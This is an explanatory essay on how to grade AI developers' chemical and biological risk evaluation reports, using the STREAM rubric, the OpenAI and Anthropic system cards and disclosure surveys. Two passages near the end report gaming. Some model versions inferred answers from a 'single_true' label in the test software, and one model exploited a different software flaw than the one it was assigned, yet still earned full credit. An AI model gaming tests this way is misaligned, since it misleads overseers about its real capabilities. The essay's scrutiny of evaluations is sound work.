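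Tracing a conclusion back to its evidence can show that it has less support than it seems to. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" for biological and chemical risk, and points out that the model passed the company's thresholds on three of four tests. But OpenAI also thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them. On the remaining two tests, Astra is above the threshold for virology questions and below it for laboratory procedures. The weak support matters little for the "High" rating, since a mistake would only make OpenAI too cautious.

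OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not "Critical" in biology deserves a closer look because a mistake would be dangerous. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary, and it set three of them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests measure how well a model predicts biological results, such as whether a changed protein will still work. OpenAI lists creative ideation as another obstacle to making a new weapon, but none of the four tests measures it directly.

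A report's summary can also word a finding more strongly than the section with the evidence does. Anthropic's executive summary states that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", while the section with the evidence concludes only that its capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold". This summary is more alarming than the evidence section, but readers should worry much more about a summary that is more reassuring than its evidence.

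Missing information is hard to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form with fixed rows for abilities, safety tests and outside risk assessments. The writer must put "N.A" in any row that has no information. The paper's sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists eleven benchmark results for abilities such as mathematics and coding, but has "N.A" in every box of the safety and outside-assessment sections. Six of the eleven ability results also lack a scoring method. A reader could make the same form on paper for any report.

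### How STREAM scoring works

The procedure gives a reader a list of strengths and gaps. STREAM turns a similar list into marks that other people can check. For each criterion, its rubric lists some elements as the minimum and others as necessary for full credit. A test partially satisfies the criterion if the report includes every minimum element, and fully satisfies it if the report also includes all or most of the others. Otherwise, the test doesn't satisfy the criterion. Graders leave out criteria that don't apply to the test.

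In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, for example, two analysts graded most of the tests separately. Each recorded the passages that supported a mark and wrote a short reason for it. All three researchers on the project then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the marks. For lack of time, only one analyst did the first grading of Google's report, though all three researchers reviewed it.

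The company's reply is useful because graders can miss a fact that is 50 pages away from the test. It also lets the company lobby for a better mark, so graders should publish their reasons, as these researchers did. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but may have been less likely than an outsider to conclude that a criterion was poor.

### Three reports from spring 2025

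The researchers applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so none of the companies could have followed it. The three reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about its chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

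| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on faulty laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because different criteria applied to each test. A partial mark counts as much as a full one here, so a score of 11 could consist mostly of partial marks.

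The researchers also took the best mark that any of the three reports earned on each criterion. By this measure, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partially satisfied, eight of them fully. (STREAM has 28 criteria, but each set of alternatives counts once here.) So a company could have improved its report a great deal by adopting its rivals' reporting practices. Some gaps, such as an unstated number of questions, would have taken minutes to fill from the benchmark's original paper.

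No report even partially met the remaining seven criteria, which included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI had set thresholds internally, but neither explained how results across the tests would combine to change its conclusion. The researchers suggested that companies publish an illustrative set of results that would indicate higher risk, without being bound by it.

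The comparison covers three reports and one kind of risk, and reasonable graders could disagree with some of the marks. It is best read as a record of good practice in early 2025.

### Two reports from September 2026

OpenAI still uses ProtocolQA, a test built from 108 published laboratory procedures with serious errors added. The model gets each procedure with a description of how the experiment went wrong, and must say how to fix it. Astra scored 41.36 percent, or 45.37 percent with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's threshold is 54 percent, the score of the 80th-percentile expert.

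Anthropic's RNA design test comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model gets RNA sequences with scores from an unexplained measurement. It has to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people since 2018. Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile person at prediction.

The table applies STREAM's first five groups of criteria to the written description of each test. Another grader might change several of the marks.

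| Criterion | GPT-6 Astra: ProtocolQA | Mythos 5.1: RNA design |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and ability | Full: troubleshooting as an obstacle for novices | Full: a design skill useful for many new weapons |
| Results that would rule danger in or out | Partial: a threshold of 54% | Partial: two human benchmarks, with a warning that the test is not sufficient alone |
| Sample question and answer | None | None |
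| Number of questions | Full: 108 | Partial: one task, but not the amount of data |
| Format and scoring | Partial: short answers, but not how they earn marks | Full: accuracy of the predicted ranking, and the score of the best design |
| Quality of the answer key | None | Partial: Dyno holds the true scores, but the card describes no checks |
| Who or what marked the answers, how, and how reliably (three criteria) | None | Mostly not applicable, because the scores are numerical |
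| Model version | Partial: the model's name only | Full: the final version |
| Safeguards | Partial: refusals, but not filters | Partial: "no safeguards" or looser ones |
| Elicitation | None: one general statement for all tests | Full: time, processor, tokens, software and attempts, though not the prompt |
| Average and best scores | Partial: one average | Partial: a chart that leaves out some runs |
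| Uncertainty and number of runs | None | Partial: eight runs and their range |
| Other conditions | Partial: the score adjusted for refusals | Full: a longer version with earlier attempts to learn from |
| Who the human experts were | Partial: 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory work | Partial: 57 people from the "leading edge" of the field |
| Human scores | Partial: the 80th percentile | Full: several percentiles, and a warning where the comparison fails |
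| How the experts worked | None | Partial: a limit of two to three hours |

The text gives no margin of error for the ProtocolQA score, but a reader can estimate one. With 108 questions, a score of 45 percent has a margin of about 9 points, or somewhat less if OpenAI averaged several runs. The upper end is close to the 54 percent threshold. The threshold is uncertain too, because the 80th percentile of 19 people depends on the scores of about four of them. "Scored below this threshold" is accurate, but the result is not a clear fail.

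The card doesn't state the number of runs, which would have taken one more clause, so readers have to infer it from the score. No whole number of correct answers out of 108 gives 41.36 percent, but 134 out of 324 does, which suggests that OpenAI averaged three runs.

Anthropic's account of the RNA test is much fuller, but its chart of the results is easy to misread. According to the caption, the chart leaves out any run that scored below the median person, so a model with eight attempts but only six points probably had two poor runs. A reader who skipped the caption would think the model more consistent than it was. The card also doesn't explain how Dyno knows the true score of a newly designed sequence that nobody has measured. Perhaps a formula generates the scores, but then the test would be further from real biology than it sounds.

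Reporting has improved since 2025, most clearly in how developers interpret their results. OpenAI now publishes a numerical threshold for each of its ten biological tests. Readers can see that three results out of four were enough for a "High" rating, although OpenAI doesn't say what it would have concluded from two. It also admits when a test has stopped working and gives scores adjusted for refusals. Anthropic's description of elicitation nearly meets a standard that no report met in 2025.

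Descriptions of the tests themselves have improved less evenly. Neither account above includes a sample question. OpenAI still justifies its changes to ProtocolQA by saying they make the test "harder and more realistic", almost the same wording that McCaslin and colleagues quoted from its o3 report. It does revise its methods, since it used the harder form of the virology test for Astra, but it seems to keep the old descriptions of older tests.

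A reader who has graded two reports will want to compare the models, but that is riskier than comparing the reports. Both companies list a test called "AAV capsid packaging prediction". Dyno developed OpenAI's test and worked with Anthropic on the other. In both, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will still assemble properly. Mythos 5.1 looks more dangerous because it exceeded Anthropic's benchmark, while Astra fell short of OpenAI's.

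But the tests are different. OpenAI gave Astra web search and 5,000 sequences with known results, and set the threshold at a correlation of 0.600 between predicted and actual rankings. Astra reached 0.528. In the main version of Anthropic's test, the model had no example results or internet access and only had to beat a simple use of ESM-2, an existing protein model. ESM-2 scored 0.288 on OpenAI's test, well below Astra. The verdicts differ at least partly because OpenAI set a higher bar.

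### How much developers publish at all

Most AI models have no published report to grade. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis, a US technology research firm, had counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
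| Of these, published by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The newspaper's account doesn't explain the other 13 releases. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results tied to a named model. It did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe, so disclosing only that an evaluation existed earned no credit. The rule is sensible but sets a low bar for content, because a single score for toxic language counts as much as a full set of tests for biological weapons. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

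The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the count doesn't show that they ran none. It also treats all releases alike. If a company tested one model and then released ten close variants, ten of the eleven releases could count as having no result. A count limited to each company's main models might or might not look better, but it would be closer to what most people want to know.

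SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published reports on some of their major models, so they would probably do better, but nobody can tell from this count how much better. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every American release, including minor ones and those that came out without a system card, such as GPT-4.1.

Published results often lack the details needed to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards*, a much larger collection, gathers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from AI tests of every kind. In 96.5 percent of cases, the record lacks at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the maximum length of the answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders' records included 16.6 percent of these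 settings and the developers' included none.

Some of these blanks may exist because the database missed settings that developers had included in their own reports. Data collection is less likely to explain the finding about independent checks, which is that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent limit about half the time. A score from a single source might therefore differ noticeably from the one another tester would get.

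The project also records which part of a benchmark a score comes from. In the researchers' example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers only to the advanced questions in a 500-question subset, though it sounds like a result for the whole mathematics benchmark. A developer could likewise quote its model's score on the most favorable part of a safety benchmark as if it covered all of it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades whole companies instead. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts awards letter grades in areas such as governance and risk assessment. These grades can help someone decide which companies to watch, but not whether a particular report supports its conclusion, because a company with good policies can still publish a poor account of a test.

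### How a grade can mislead

Graders easily mistake length for content. Anthropic's card has about 40 pages on general abilities such as coding and office work, more than twice as many as on chemical and biological weapons. Those pages are useful to customers, but they add nothing to the case that the model is safe. OpenAI's description of ProtocolQA has fewer than 150 words, and another 100 words could fill most of its gaps. A grader who grades the report one test at a time, with the passage in front of them, is much less likely to reward length.

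A report can also earn a good mark for describing a bad test. OpenAI is retiring a biological test in which the model gets five candidate proteins and must identify which ones will attach to a target. Exactly one always does, but the test isn't supposed to reveal that. OpenAI found that some versions of the model had inferred it from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". If only an exact answer earns credit, knowing this would raise the score for random guessing from about 3 percent to 20 percent, not far below the old threshold of 30 percent. A developer could have described every other feature of this test perfectly and earned excellent marks without noticing the label.

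ExploitBench, the test of attacks on known software flaws, has a different weakness. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and used it to run its own code, which earns full credit under the benchmark's rules. OpenAI reported this itself, and a reader learns more from this example than from Astra's score of 100 percent. STREAM has a criterion for sample questions and answers, but none for reading through the results and describing what went wrong.

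Once companies know the criteria, they can write their reports to score well. Suppose Model K's developer satisfies 11 of 20 criteria. It could raise its score to perhaps 15 by adding the number of questions, the name of the marking model, the experts' job titles and how long the safety team had to review the results. It would still not have said how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, or which result would have stopped the release. Either disclosure might embarrass the developer, and neither would add more to its score than the number of questions does.

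Checklists are still useful. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to write to theirs, and the extra facts would help readers even if developers included them to get a better score. The problem is adding up the marks. A reader judging a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should look first at elicitation, however well the report does elsewhere. If the claim is that safeguards work, the reader should first check how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded.

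Graders can also make the marks harder to game by asking questions that aren't on the list. Dhar and colleagues propose that developers give readers a form for challenging a claim, name the team that will answer, and publish deadlines for its replies. If a challenge is right, the developer should correct the report or rerun the test. A reader could then ask OpenAI how many times it ran ProtocolQA, or ask Anthropic how many runs are missing from its chart.
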